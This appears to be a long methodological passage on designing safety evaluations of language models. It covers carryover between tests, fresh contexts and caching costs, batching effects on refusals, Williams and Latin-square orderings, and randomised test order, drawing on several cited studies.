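- The configuration that Inspect generates cuts the sandbox off from the internet. A tester who supplies a different one replaces that setting too, and the usual result is that the agent can reach the internet.
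- With checkpoints switched on, an item that crashes resumes from its last saved state, including any saved messages and files. UK AISI designed this for recovery, and it is useful for long tasks, but a resumed attempt is not a fresh start.

NVIDIA's *Sandbox Orchestration* describes giving each problem in an agent test its own file system, network and process space. EvalScope's *Sandbox Execution* describes a new container (a lightweight, self-contained environment for running software) for each item in an agent test. For running code, typically to score code benchmarks, it describes a pool of reused containers. A tester who uses the pool should check that one item's code can't leave behind anything that changes the next item's score.

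### Changes in the served model

A fresh context controls what the model can see, but the model itself may change during the campaign. Many providers let testers request a model by a general name and then choose which version responds. Temkit could not pin Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.6 to a dated version and notes that the same name may later refer to an updated model without notice. If that happens between test A and test B, the two scores describe different models, even if each test ran in a fresh context.

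Some requests may not reach the intended model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, most of the company's applications send flagged cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Claude Opus 5. Developers who use the API have to set up such a fallback themselves. A score on a test of dangerous biology requests could therefore be based partly on Opus 5's answers. That score may be the right one for the product, but reporting it as a measurement of Fable 5.2 alone would be a mistake. The tester should record which model answered each item wherever the service provides this.

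The test environment can also change. By default, Inspect builds its sandbox from a published software image with a general label, and the publisher can assign that label to a newer version at any time. UK AISI recommends specifying the exact version.

### Other requests in the same batch

Servers usually process several requests together in a batch because this is faster. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on the size of the batch. If two next tokens are almost equally likely, this difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. This can happen even when the software always takes the most likely token.

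*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured how often batching changes a refusal. The first experiment compared the same prompts under different batch conditions in three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. Under automatic scoring, the label changed in 0.51% of safety comparisons and 0.14% of ability comparisons. Kadadekar then read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real. The others were scoring errors, for instance when a model had refused both times in different words. The corrected rate was about 0.16%.

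In a later experiment, Kadadekar tested the cause by rerunning 55 cases in which the label had seemed to flip, using vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. With standard settings, 22 of the 55 labels flipped. With a setting that makes the arithmetic independent of the batch, none flipped, and the wording of every answer stayed the same. For these models and this software, the rounding explanation looks right.

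However, the 55 cases had already appeared sensitive to batching, so 22 out of 55 is not an estimate of how often refusals flip in general. At the corrected rate of 0.16%, fewer than one item in a 500-item test would flip. In an extension to 15 models, the rate ranged from zero to 2.39%, but those figures rely on automatic scoring alone. Even if the highest rate were accurate and every flip went in the same direction, the score on a 500-item test would change by 2.4 percentage points.

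Flips may well go both ways and partly cancel out. Across the 15 models, 159 flips were from compliance to refusal and 81 were from refusal to compliance. In another experiment, which varied the other requests being processed at the same time, 28 of 31 flips were towards the unsafe answer. That experiment detected no overall effect on safety, but it could not reliably have detected one smaller than 4.7 points. Kadadekar confirmed that requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases, which makes the lack of a detected effect less informative.

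So batching seems a much smaller problem than carryover, at least in small models. It matters most to testers who need to reproduce individual answers exactly. If they run the model on their own server, they can turn on the batch-independent setting, or follow Kadadekar's advice and test with the same software and batch settings as the deployed system. Testers using a commercial service usually can't control these settings.

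### What fresh contexts cost

Temkit recommends a fresh context for each high-stakes judgment but warns that it costs more because it loses the discount for repeated text. This belief about cost is common.

Suppose a test has 20 items of 500 tokens each. Every item needs the same 3,000-token preamble, such as instructions and tool descriptions, and every answer is 200 tokens long. The tester could put all the items in one combined prompt, give each a fresh context, or ask them one at a time in a growing conversation. The input in each case is:

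- Combined prompt: 3,000 + 20 × 500 = 13,000 tokens
- Fresh contexts: 20 × (3,000 + 500) = 70,000 tokens
- Growing conversation: 20 × 3,000 + 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) + 200 × (1 + 2 + … + 19) = 203,000 tokens

The conversation is the most expensive option because the software resends all of it with every request. The last request includes all 20 items and the 19 earlier answers. The combined prompt is the cheapest, but it provides no isolation, since the model writes each answer with every item and all its earlier answers in context.

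Providers reduce the cost of repeated text through prompt caching, which stores the processing of the beginning of a prompt and reuses it when a later request begins in exactly the same way. Tests run in fresh contexts can still get this discount if the tester caches the preamble they share. Caching doesn't leak information from one test into another, since, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the response is identical to the one the model would give without it.

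Assume first that cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and that storing them costs nothing extra. With fresh contexts, the tester pays full price for the first copy of the preamble and for all the items, which together come to 13,000 tokens. The other 19 copies of the preamble contain 57,000 tokens and cost the equivalent of 5,700 full-price tokens, for a total of 18,700. The conversation has 16,800 new tokens and 186,200 repeated ones, which cost the equivalent of 18,620, for a total of 35,420.

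Current prices are slightly different. Anthropic and OpenAI's *Flagship models* both list a price of 1.25 times the normal rate for writing text to the cache for the shortest period, which is 5 minutes at Anthropic and 30 minutes at OpenAI. On the newest large models, reading it back costs less than a tenth of the normal rate. The table gives the input cost of the whole test in normally priced tokens:

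| Price of cached text | Example models | Combined prompt | Fresh contexts | Growing conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No caching | | 13,000 | 70,000 | 203,000 |
| 10% | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 13,000 | 19,450 | 39,620 |
| 5% | GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 | 13,000 | 16,600 | 30,310 |
| 2.5% | Claude Fable 5.2 | 13,000 | 15,175 | 25,655 |

Fresh contexts cost less than the conversation in every row. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, the whole test, including the answers, costs about 26 cents as a combined prompt, 28 cents in fresh contexts and 37 cents as a conversation.

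Fresh contexts cost more than a single conversation only when the conversation benefits from the cache and the fresh contexts don't. They then cost 70,000, against at most 39,620 for the conversation. This can easily happen by accident. Anthropic's cache becomes available only once the first response has started, so a tester who sends all 20 requests at once pays full price for all of them. The tester can avoid this by sending one request, waiting for its response to begin, and then sending the rest.

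Each model also has a minimum length for cached text, from 512 to 4,096 tokens depending on the model. The minimum for Claude Opus 4.6 is 4,096, so the 3,000-token preamble is too short to cache, but the conversation passes the minimum at its second item. On that model, the fresh contexts cost 70,000 and the conversation about 43,000. But if the preamble is shorter than about 1,200 tokens, fresh contexts are cheaper even without a cache, in this example with cached text at a tenth of the price.

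Fresh contexts also make each request independent of earlier answers, so the tester can run all the requests in parallel, or submit them for delayed processing at half price under the scheme in Anthropic's *Pricing*. The tester can't use this discount in the same way for a conversation, because each request depends on the previous answer.

Agent tests incur container charges as well as token charges, so isolating their files can cost more than isolating their conversations. OpenAI charges 3 cents for 20 minutes of a small container, with a five-minute minimum where it bills by the minute. Running twenty short items in separate containers would cost at least 15 cents, compared with 3 cents if they shared one container for 20 minutes.

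### Does an isolated score describe a deployed agent?

The main objection to fresh contexts is that they test an agent only on the first task of a session. Sun and colleagues criticize existing safety benchmarks for this, since deployed agents often work through many tasks in a session. If an agent handles 50 tasks in a session, the first is only 2% of them. The gap between testing and deployment is widening as agents work for longer. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.2 as able to run engineering work for days and coordinate more than a thousand other agents.

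Safe rates rose after ordinary tasks in SODA but fell during long adversarial conversations. An isolated score may therefore be too low or too high for a deployed agent, depending on what the agent has been doing, so no standard correction would fix the error.

The usual defense of isolation is that it makes scores comparable. Every model starts each item with the same empty history, and another tester can repeat a single test without having the rest of the battery. Adding or dropping a test doesn't change the other scores. Running the whole battery in one session would lose these advantages without making the test realistic, because few deployed agents have to refuse 500 harmful requests in a row.

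This reply is a convincing case against the single long session, but it only partly answers the objection, because comparable scores can still lead to the wrong practical decision. In SODA, some models swapped places in the safety ranking after they had done some work, so a buyer who chose the safer model by its isolated score could have ended up with the less safe one for long sessions.

The usefulness of an isolated score, measured in a fresh context, depends on the risk. For deliberate misuse, it is directly useful because an attacker can open a new session and make the harmful request first. For accidents, such as deleting the wrong files late in a long job, nobody chooses the moment, so a score measured after prior work is more informative. Sun and colleagues recommend having an agent complete five to ten ordinary tasks before it might receive a harmful request. An agent deployed this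 way never receives one with an empty history, so the isolated score describes a situation that never occurs in its deployment.

A reasonable compromise is to report the isolated score and add a stated amount of prior work as a separate condition. Anthropic advises both that an agent under test should work much as it does in production and that every attempt should start from a clean environment. The two fit together if the tester starts clean and then adds the history on purpose. The procedure is:

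1. Choose ordinary tasks that resemble the planned use.
2. Have the model actually do them, and save the conversation and the state of its files and accounts.
3. Start every item from its own copy of that saved state, so that the items still can't affect each other.
4. Report the number and kind of tasks, where they came from, and the developer's instructions.

Caching a saved history and reusing it for every item keeps the cost down. If each of the 20 items above followed twenty earlier tasks of the same size, every item would start with the same 17,000 tokens of text. Without caching, the evaluator would pay for 350,000 input tokens. At Claude Fable 5.2's cache price, the cost would be equivalent to about 39,000 input tokens, plus the cost of producing the history once. But the score would then depend on one particular history, so it is safer to use several, with the tasks drawn at random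 as in SODA.

The amount of prior work also needs thought, because the models in SODA improved at different rates. Testing after both 5 and 20 tasks, for example, would show whether the score has levelled off or is still changing.

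## Balancing the order with Latin squares

Fresh contexts are usually better, but sometimes the tests have to share a session. A tester may be evaluating a product whose memory only its developer can switch off, or an agent in a simulated office that takes hours to set up. A developer may also want to know how safely an agent behaves over a whole session, as it works through a queue of tasks. Li and Ding (2026) note in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* that a model screening grant proposals may need to see the whole batch, because it judges each proposal against the others.

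In these cases the tester can't stop earlier tests from affecting later ones, but can choose which tests come earlier and how often.

### Running every order

Complete counterbalancing means running every possible order equally often. Two tests have only two orders, as in Gallup's poll about Clinton and Gore. Kang also used both orders for pairs of questions to language models, asking both questions in one conversation. Unlike a pollster, Kang could set the answer to the first question, and wrote each possible answer into the conversation in turn to show how the second answer depends on the first.

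A battery of *k* tests can be run in *k*! = *k* × (*k* − 1) × … × 1 orders, which is 24 for four tests, 720 for six, 40,320 for eight and 3,628,800 for ten. At a dollar a session, complete counterbalancing of ten tests would cost $3.6 million per model, whereas a Latin square needs only ten orders.

### From a cyclic square to a Williams design

The simplest Latin square is cyclic. Each later row is the previous row with its first test moved to the end. The table shows this square beside a Williams design for the same four tests.

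| Run | Cyclic square | Williams design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B C D | A B D C |
| 2 | B C D A | B C A D |
| 3 | C D A B | C D B A |
| 4 | D A B C | D A C B |

In both squares, each test appears in each position once, so a pure position effect changes every average by the same amount. If coming last lowers any test's score by 5 points, each test's average falls by 1.25 points.

The two squares differ in which tests are neighbours. In the cyclic square, B comes straight after A in three of the four runs and never straight after C or D. In the Williams design, each of the 12 ordered pairs (A then B, B then A, A then C and so on) occurs exactly once.

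To build a Williams design for an even number of tests:

1. Number the tests from 0 to *k* − 1.
2. Write the first row as 0, 1, *k* − 1, 2, *k* − 2 and so on, alternating between low and high numbers until every test is in the row.
3. Make each new row by adding 1 to every number in the row above, replacing *k* with 0.

For four tests, the first row is 0, 1, 3, 2, which is A B D C. For six, it is 0, 1, 5, 2, 4, 3, which is A B F C E D.

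The rule works because each row contains every size of step between neighbours once. If the four tests are points on a circle, going from 0 to 1 is a step of 1, from 1 to 3 a step of 2, and from 3 forward round to 2 a step of 3. Adding 1 to a whole row leaves these steps unchanged but starts each from a different test, so every ordered pair occurs once across the four rows. In the cyclic square every step is 1, so only four of the 12 pairs occur.

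With an odd number of tests, this method can't produce a balanced square on its own. The steps along a row would have to be 1, 2, … , *k* − 1 in some order, which add up to *k*(*k* − 1)/2. When *k* is odd, that sum is a multiple of *k*, so the row would end on the test it started with. For five tests, the steps add up to 10, which is twice round the circle.

Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, therefore used *k* orders for an even number of treatments and 2*k* for an odd number. For an odd number, the second square reverses each row of the first. With five tests, the first row is A B E C D, which has steps of 1, 3, 3 and 1 modulo 5. Its reverse has steps of 4, 2, 2 and 4. The ten rows contain every ordered pair of adjacent tests twice.

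Some odd numbers of tests need only one balanced square, though textbooks often require two for all of them. Ollis (2021), in *Roman and Vatican crossover designs*, cites proofs that a single balanced square exists for every number of tests that is not prime. Nine tests therefore need only nine orders, but the simple rule above won't produce them. For three, five or seven tests, the pair of squares is the standard choice.

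Sailer's *Construction of Williams Designs* documents a free R function that returns the table of orders for any number of tests. *The Construction of a Williams Design and Randomization in Cross-Over Clinical Trials*, by Wang, Wang and Gong, provides a free program that also randomises the design and can reproduce it from the same random seed. The tester should at least assign the letters A, B and so on to the tests at random, so that nobody's preferences influence the orders.

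### Both squares in the invented battery

In the invented battery, A adds 8 points to every later test in the session and nothing else matters. The average error for each test therefore depends on how often A comes before it:

| Test | Runs with A earlier, cyclic | Average error | Runs with A earlier, Williams | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 3 of 4 | +6 | 2 of 4 | +4 |
| C | 2 of 4 | +4 | 2 of 4 | +4 |
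| D | 1 of 4 | +2 | 2 of 4 | +4 |

Suppose that B, C and D would all score 80% in a fresh context. The cyclic square gives them 86%, 84% and 82%, so the model seems better at resisting flattery than at telling the truth under pressure, but only because of the design. The Williams design gives all three 84%, so they can be compared with each other, but each is still 4 points above its isolated score. More runs of the same square would not reduce the error.

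Comparisons with A are still off by 4 points, because A can't come before itself and so doesn't benefit from its own effect. In general, balance gives each test an equal share of the effects of the *other* tests. The averages are fully comparable only if those effects come to about the same total for each test.

### The additive model

Statisticians usually analyse these designs with an additive model. For test *t* in position *p*, straight after test *u*, it is

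score = *s*(*t*) + *π*(*p*) + *c*(*u*) + error,

where *s* is the level of the test itself, *π* is the effect of its position and *c* is the carryover from the test just before it. The first test in a session has no carryover term. The model assumes that only the previous test matters, that this test has the same effect on whatever follows, and that the effects add up.

The first assumption comes from medicine and agriculture. Penn State's course notes, *Definitions with a Crossover Design*, give two reasons for it. If the carryover from the previous treatment is negligible, the carryover from earlier ones usually is too, and designs that allow for longer effects are cumbersome. The assumption is reasonable for a drug that wears off, but less convincing for text that stays in a model's context.

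Li and Ding measured how far back the effect reaches in three models acting as judges. Each judge read the same 30 research proposals in 200 batches, every batch in a new order, and accepted or rejected each proposal in turn. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that came straight after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came straight after an acceptance. The usual assumption held for Gemini, since the previous verdict was enough to describe its behaviour. It did not hold for GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, where the best statistical model needed the previous three verdicts.

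If the assumption is wrong, the analysis can be misleading even when the design is perfectly balanced. Suppose a tester fits the additive model by least squares to the Williams runs of the invented battery, where A affects all later tests. The fitted model contains three errors:

- It shows scores rising by 2 points with each position, although position has no effect. A has already appeared in none of the runs at position 1, one at position 2, two at position 3 and three at position 4.
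- It estimates that A's carryover is 4.4 points larger than that of the other tests. The true difference is 8.
- Its estimate of the isolated score is 2.2 points too low for A and 0.7 points too high for B, C and D.

A better way to find the isolated scores is to take them from the first column of the square, where each test runs once with nothing before it. This requires no statistical model, but it uses only a quarter of the data. With 500 independent items, the 95% margin of error on a score of 80% is about 3.5 points.

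### Effects that last

Williams designs have a second kind of balance that makes them useful even when carryover lasts. In the design for four tests, the third row is the first row reversed, and the fourth is the second reversed. Every design for an even number of tests built with the rule above also pairs each row with its reverse, and designs for an odd number include the reversed rows by construction. If A comes before B in one order, it comes after B in the reversed order, so every test comes before every other test in exactly half of the runs.

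If effects last for the whole session and add up, the average for each test is

isolated score + ½ × (the sum of the effects of all the other tests on it).

Running all *k*! orders would give the same result. In the invented battery, four runs produce the same 84% as 24 runs. Unlike the additive model above, the formula also allows A to affect each test differently.

How well each square works therefore depends on how long A's effect lasts. The table gives the average errors for B, C and D in points:

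| A adds 8 points to | Cyclic: B, C, D | Williams: B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| Every later test | 6, 4, 2 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Only the next test | 6, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| The next test, then half as much at each further step | 6, 2, 0.5 | 3, 2.5, 3 |

The Williams design treats the tests equally in the first two cases and almost equally in the third. For larger batteries with fading effects, some squares spread the tests more evenly, because each test follows each other test at most once at any given distance. Ollis notes that such a square exists whenever *k* + 1 is prime, which includes 4, 6, 10 and 12 tests. The usual Williams design for six tests is not one of these squares, but a square that starts with A E F C B D is. It takes the same number of runs, so there is little reason not to use it.

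### Effects that don't add up

The half-and-half balance covers pairs of tests. It doesn't control how often a test comes after two particular tests together, which matters when the effects of those two tests interact.

Suppose B also raises later scores by 8 points, but a test that comes after both A and B still gains only 8. This is plausible, since Temkit's judges shifted about as much after 5 earlier questions as after 50. In the Williams design, C comes after at least one of A and B in three runs out of four, and D in only two. C's average score is then 6 points too high and D's is 4 points too high, so the design creates a 2-point difference between two tests on which the model performs equally well. Using all 24 orders would make both averages 5.3 points too high.

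More orders can solve this without using all 24. Williams described designs with *k*(*k* − 1) orders that balance the effects of any number of earlier treatments, if *k* is a prime or a power of a prime and the effects don't interact. For four tests this means 12 orders. One such set contains every order that can be reached from A B C D in an even number of swaps. It also happens to fix this example, because C and D each come after at least one of A and B in 8 of the 12 orders. The same paper describes designs specifically for two preceding treatments and their interaction.

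Effects can also fail to add up because scores can't exceed 100%. A test at 98%, for example, can't gain 8 points. Li and Ding avoid this problem by adding effects in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of a "yes" divided by the chance of a "no". On this scale, an effect that raises a score from 80% to 88% would raise 50% to 65% but 98% to only 98.9%, which makes log-odds more sensible than percentage points for safety scores near 100%. They tested how well their model predicted the rate at which one verdict follows another, using 100 new batches per judge. Of the 36 observed rates, 34 fell inside the model's 95% ranges.

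### Lost sessions and lasting changes

The balance depends on completing the whole square. Suppose the run D A C B crashes and the tester averages the other three runs. A comes before B and C in one of those runs but before D in two. The averages for B and C are therefore 2.7 points too high and the average for D is 5.3 points too high, so the scores lose the comparability that the design was meant to provide.

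If a crash interrupts an order, the obvious solution is to repeat that order from the beginning in a new session, since resuming it halfway could change the history. If the model or the service may have changed since the other runs, repeating the whole square is safer. Results from before the crash are still valid, since later tests can't affect earlier ones, but adding them to the averages would give some tests more runs than others.

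The reason a session failed also matters. A provider's outage is unrelated to the order of the tests. But if a long agent test fills the context, sessions that start with it may fail more often, and a repeat is likely to fail in the same way. The tester then has to shorten the test or give up the balanced average. In any case, the tester should report how many sessions failed in each order.

Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026), in *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, set such a rule before collecting any data. They retried a failed answer up to four times before recording it as missing. They decided not to collect missing answers later, because these would have come from a different period from the rest. Of 7,200 planned answers, 40 were missing, and mechanical checks removed another 78 unusable ones, such as streams of one repeated character. None of the checks used the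 model's name or the quantity under study, so the researchers couldn't select answers that suited their hypothesis.

Some tests leave lasting changes in the environment. If test C lets an agent delete files that test D needs, D may become impossible after C rather than just harder, and an average of runs where D was possible and runs where it wasn't is not informative. When only the conversation needs to carry over, the tester can restore the files between tests and keep the context.

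If the files can't be restored, the destructive test, C, should come last. The tester can run A, B and D in the six balanced orders for three tests and put C at the end of each. In the invented battery, the scores for B and D would be 4 points too high, and the score for C would be 8 points too high because A would always come before C. The report should label C's result as a score after prior work.

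Researchers who study people face similar restrictions. *Design and analysis for constrained order-of-addition experiments* (2025) describes a study at George Mason University in which participants answered six questions. Constraints allowed only 24 of the 720 possible orders. In an analysis based on which question of each pair came first, however far apart they were, the order of two of the pairs affected the total score. The same kind of analysis suits a battery in which earlier text can affect later responses at any distance.

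### Latin squares in model evaluation

The closest published example to a balanced battery is *StochasT*, in which Qing, Mao and Gong (2026) asked a model several questions about one image in a single conversation and varied the question order with a Williams design. They rejected simple rotation because it keeps most neighbouring questions next to each other.

When the number of questions was odd, they added an unscored dummy question asking for a brief description of the image. With the dummy, five questions need six orders instead of ten. A safety tester could also add a dummy test, but it may not be neutral. In the agent experiments by Sun and colleagues, a single ordinary task raised one model's safe rate by 33 points.

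Qing and colleagues reported both the average accuracy over all the orders and the percentage of questions that the model answered correctly in every order. Across four datasets, Qwen2.5-VL-3B averaged 57.3% on the first score and 38.5% on the second, so it answered many questions correctly in some orders but not in others.

The strict score is appealing for safety testing because a model that behaves well in only three orders out of four is a worry. However, the score falls as the number of orders grows, even if order has no effect. A model with an independent 95% chance of a safe answer on each run would be safe in all four orders on 81% of items, and in all ten on only 60%. A strict score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the score from the same number of repeats in one fixed order.

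Vega-Barbas and colleagues used a Williams design of order ten. They asked 16 models to write an assessment of a psychotherapy case, choosing from a list of ten therapeutic approaches. Since models may favour options near the start or end of a list, the researchers varied its order using the ten rows of the square. They used each row three times for each of 15 cases, for a total of 450 answers per model, and gave every model the same orders. The design balanced the order of a list within a prompt, and each answer had a fresh context, so the study is an example of good procedure but not evidence about carryover between tests.

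The benefit of a Williams design over random orders can be small. Li and Ding simulated judges choosing the best of six items from 6, 12 or 18 batches. A judge modelled on Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the right item more often with the Williams design, by 1.2, 2.0 and 3.1 percentage points respectively. The design made no detectable difference for a judge modelled on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The two judges differ mainly in how they treat the first item. In a batch of equally good items, the simulated Claude judge accepted the first 91% of the time and the second only 42%, while the Gemini judge accepted them 66% and 70% of the time. Balancing the order helps little when position hardly matters. It also helps less as the number of items grows, because only one item in each batch can come first.

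### How an average can hide a bias

Balancing the order can also hide an order effect that a tester should know about. In the invented battery, the Williams design gives this model an average of 84% on test B. A second model that scores 84% on B whether or not A comes before it would get the same average, even though only the first model's score depends on the order.

Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, found a real case of this in the order of answer options. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas, each with two defensible options labelled A and B, and collected 40 answers per dilemma. They swapped the labels in half of the trials to cancel any preference for a letter. Then they measured how strongly each model favoured one option, on a scale from 0 for an even split to 1 for the same choice every time.

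A model that always answers "B" gets an even split on this measure. It picks one option in half of the trials and the other option in the other half, so it looks perfectly neutral although it may have ignored the content. The three models that seemed most neutral were also the ones that most often kept the same letter when the labels changed:

| Model | Strength of preference | Dilemmas with the same majority letter after the swap |
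|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.06 | 18 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 | 11 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 | 9 of 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.95 | 0 of 18 |

An indifferent model would keep the same majority letter in about 6 of the 18 dilemmas by chance. DeepSeek's and Opus's results are clearly above that, but Sonnet's 9 could be luck. Across all nine models, the correlation between the two measures was −0.986. The measures are bound to move in opposite directions, which makes the correlation less impressive, because a dilemma on which the model sticks to one letter adds almost nothing to the strength of preference.

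Better evidence comes from repeating the measurement under other conditions. When Won and colleagues switched from a command-line tool to Anthropic's API, the share of dilemmas where Opus chose the same letter fell from 61% to 39%, and its strength of preference rose from 0.34 to 0.66. With reasoning switched on, the share fell to 22% and the strength stayed about the same (0.64). DeepSeek's strength of preference rose from 0.06 to 0.63 once it had room to reason. The apparent neutrality came largely from the way the researchers had accessed the models.

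This study is about answer labels and doesn't show that the order of whole tests has the same effect. But the arithmetic is the same, so averaging over balanced orders cancels any effect that changes sign with the order, including differences a reader would want to know about.

Won and colleagues recommend keeping counterbalancing and publishing the share of items with the same letter beside every measure of preference. They treat a low preference as uninterpretable until the tester has shown that any habit of sticking to one letter is smaller than a limit set in advance. A share that chance could explain, like Sonnet's, is not enough, because failing to detect the habit doesn't prove that it is absent. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, goes further and reports each effect separately. Fitch gave Google's Gemma 4-e4b two documents that recommended different words, and swapped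 both the order of the documents and the word that each one recommended. Comparing the four versions separates the effects of the word, the document's label and the document's position. The model favoured the first document in all ten conditions, but how strongly it did so varied about fivefold with the wording. Averaging over the two orders would have removed this preference from the results.

For a battery, the equivalent is to publish each test's score in every order. For test B, the Williams design gives:

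| Order | Position of B | A before B? | Safe rate on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B D C | 2 | Yes | 88% |
| B C A D | 1 | No | 80% |
| C D B A | 3 | No | 80% |
| D A C B | 4 | Yes | 88% |

The scores in this table average 84%, but the average doesn't show how they vary with the order. The second row is the isolated score. The third row makes a position effect unlikely, since B scores 80% with two tests before it and 88% when only A comes before it. A developer who requires at least 83% would pass this model on its average, even though it scores below 83% in half of the orders.

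## Drawing a new random order for each run

The main alternative to a balanced set of orders is to shuffle the tests again before every run. This works for any number of tests and runs, and the tester doesn't need to know how many later tests an earlier one can affect. But with only a few runs, the orders can come out unbalanced.

Random orders seem to be rare even in fields where measuring performance is routine. *Avoiding the Ordering Trap in Systems Performance Measurement* (Duplyakin, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) examined 56 papers on computer systems. Only four stated the order of their experiments, and none of the published code used a random one. The researchers then ran 25 speed benchmarks on about 1,700 servers, using one fixed order for about half the runs and a new random order for each of the others. In 72% of the 1,880 combinations of benchmark, settings and hardware, the 95%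 confidence intervals for the fixed and random orders did not overlap. Servers carry over heat and cached data between tests, not conversation, so we can infer little about language models from that percentage, but the procedure transfers well.

### The procedure

For a battery whose tests share a session, the tester should:

1. Fix the list of tests and the number of runs in advance.
2. Draw a separate random order for each run, and save all the orders before the first run starts.
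3. Give every model in the comparison the same set of orders.
4. Start each run in a fresh context.
5. Log the seed, the planned order, the order that actually ran and the start time of each test.

The seed is the number that starts a random number generator, and the same seed normally reproduces the same orders. The tester should save the orders as well as the seed, because the same seed can produce different orders in different software.

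In *AMEL*, Temkit computed the random seeds with a Python function whose output changes each time the program starts, unless the user fixes a setting. After a full disk interrupted the work on Qwen3 30B, two copies of the recovery script ran at once. They generated different seeds for the same conditions and left 2,186 duplicate rows. Keeping the first of each pair gave this model an effect (Cohen's *d*) of +0.10, which was not significant, while keeping the last gave a clearly significant +0.22. With a saved list, both copies would at least have used the same histories.

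### Tests, items and job times

A tester can shuffle the tests in the battery, the items in a test, or the times at which jobs go to the server. Each kind of shuffling deals with a different problem, and doing one does not do the others.

Shuffling the tests changes which tests come before B. It matters only if something carries over from one test to the next.

Shuffling the items matters in the same way when they share a conversation. If each item has a fresh context, the shuffle changes only when each request goes out. Inspect has a setting for the order of items, described in UK AISI's *inspect_ai*, and a separate seed for the randomness in the model's answers. Inspect can also run several items in parallel, so start times are a better record of the order in which items ran than the shuffled list.

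The time a job runs matters if a hosted model performs better at some hours than at others. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (Tschisgale and Wulff, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. The researchers gave one fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for almost three months, collecting 6,930 answers. The average score was 0.63 out of 1, with no long-term drift. Daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of the variance between time points, and their combined swing from peak to trough was 0.14. The size of this swing is uncertain because the study used only one problem and one model, and sampling alone gives each average of ten answers a standard error of about 0.08.

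Other evidence is thinner. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) found GPT-4.1's average results fairly stable over five days, although responses were faster at the weekend. *GardenBench* (2026) found that every model's scores on the same tasks fluctuated slightly from day to day over two weeks in August 2026, and that two DeepSeek models fluctuated most. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) mentions that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, but it did not measure the effect. None of these studies looked at safety scores.

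Even so, spreading the runs over several hours and days, as Anthropic suggests for public coding tests, takes little effort. If a tester runs one model on Monday morning and another on Saturday night, any effect of the time becomes part of the measured difference between the models. The tester can avoid this by running all the models in each time slot, with the same test order, and shuffling which model goes first. If every item has a fresh context, the tester can shuffle all the models' jobs into one queue.

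*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), a study of how reliably models judge pairs of answers, used a fixed schedule of calls in its first experiment. Drift over time or carryover between calls could therefore have explained the results, so the researchers had to repeat the experiment with a schedule that balanced both.

### What randomization guarantees

Shuffling the tests independently for each run gives every test the same chance of taking any position and of following any other test. It also prevents a systematic link between a test and anything else that changes during a run, including things the tester never thought of. A Williams design balances only positions and which test follows which.

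Random ordering balances test positions only on average over many shuffles. Four random orders of four tests have a 1 in 576 chance of forming a Latin square, in which each test appears once in each position. Even in ten runs, test B has a 5.6% chance of never coming first, which would leave the tester with no isolated score for B.

In the invented battery, A comes before B in half of all possible orders, which gives B's score a standard deviation of 4 points. The average over *R* independent runs therefore has a standard error of

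4/√*R* points.

The random draw of orders adds an error of 1.3 points for 10 runs and 0.4 for 100. At 10 runs of a 500-item test, this is larger than the sampling error from the 5,000 independent answers, which is about 0.5 points. A Williams design removes the error from the random draw because A comes before B in exactly half of its runs.

This can affect a decision. Suppose a developer requires an average of at least 85% on B, and the model's true average across orders is 84%, so it should fail. With 10 random orders, it passes about 17% of the time because A happens to come before B in seven or more runs. With 100 orders, it passes by chance less than 1% of the time.

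For an effect of any other size, the standard error is half the effect divided by √*R*. If several tests affect B, the errors combine, because when B runs late, it runs after most of them. If A, C and D each added 4 points, the standard error would be 4.5/√*R*.

With more runs, the average settles at 84%, not at the isolated score of 80%. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, found the same kind of gap in real models. They had five small open-weight models grade harmful comments and short student answers, either one at a time or in random batches of 25 per prompt. A single random batch gave a different decision from grading the item alone on 10.9% to 19.8% of items. Taking the majority verdict from fifteen random batches reduced this only to between 8.4% and 17.8%.

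Xie and Alanwar also tested whether shuffling the items within a batch is enough. They graded two batches that shared an item but had different neighbours, each in nine orders, and took the majority verdict from each batch. Between 52% and 60% of the disagreements over the shared items remained. Shuffling reorders an item's neighbours but doesn't replace them, so a tester who splits a long test into several conversations should also redraw which items go together.

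Random orders can't correct a poor choice of summary either. Li and Ding simulated a judge rating two groups of 15 items with the same average quality, measured in log-odds, but with more variation in one group. The plain average of the verdicts favoured the more varied group in 83% of simulations with 30 random orders and in 98% with 150, so more data made the wrong answer more consistent. This is an error only if the aim is to compare quality in log-odds. The plain average is the right summary for measuring what percentage of answers were safe.

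### Why compared models should share their orders

Li and Ding gave their three judges identical sets of 200 orders. Suppose two models in the invented battery both gain 8 points on B when it comes after A. If they share the same orders, A comes before B equally often for both, so the gain cancels when the tester subtracts one model's score from the other's. With separate orders, the difference between their average scores on B over 10 runs has a standard error of 1.8 points, even if the models are identical.

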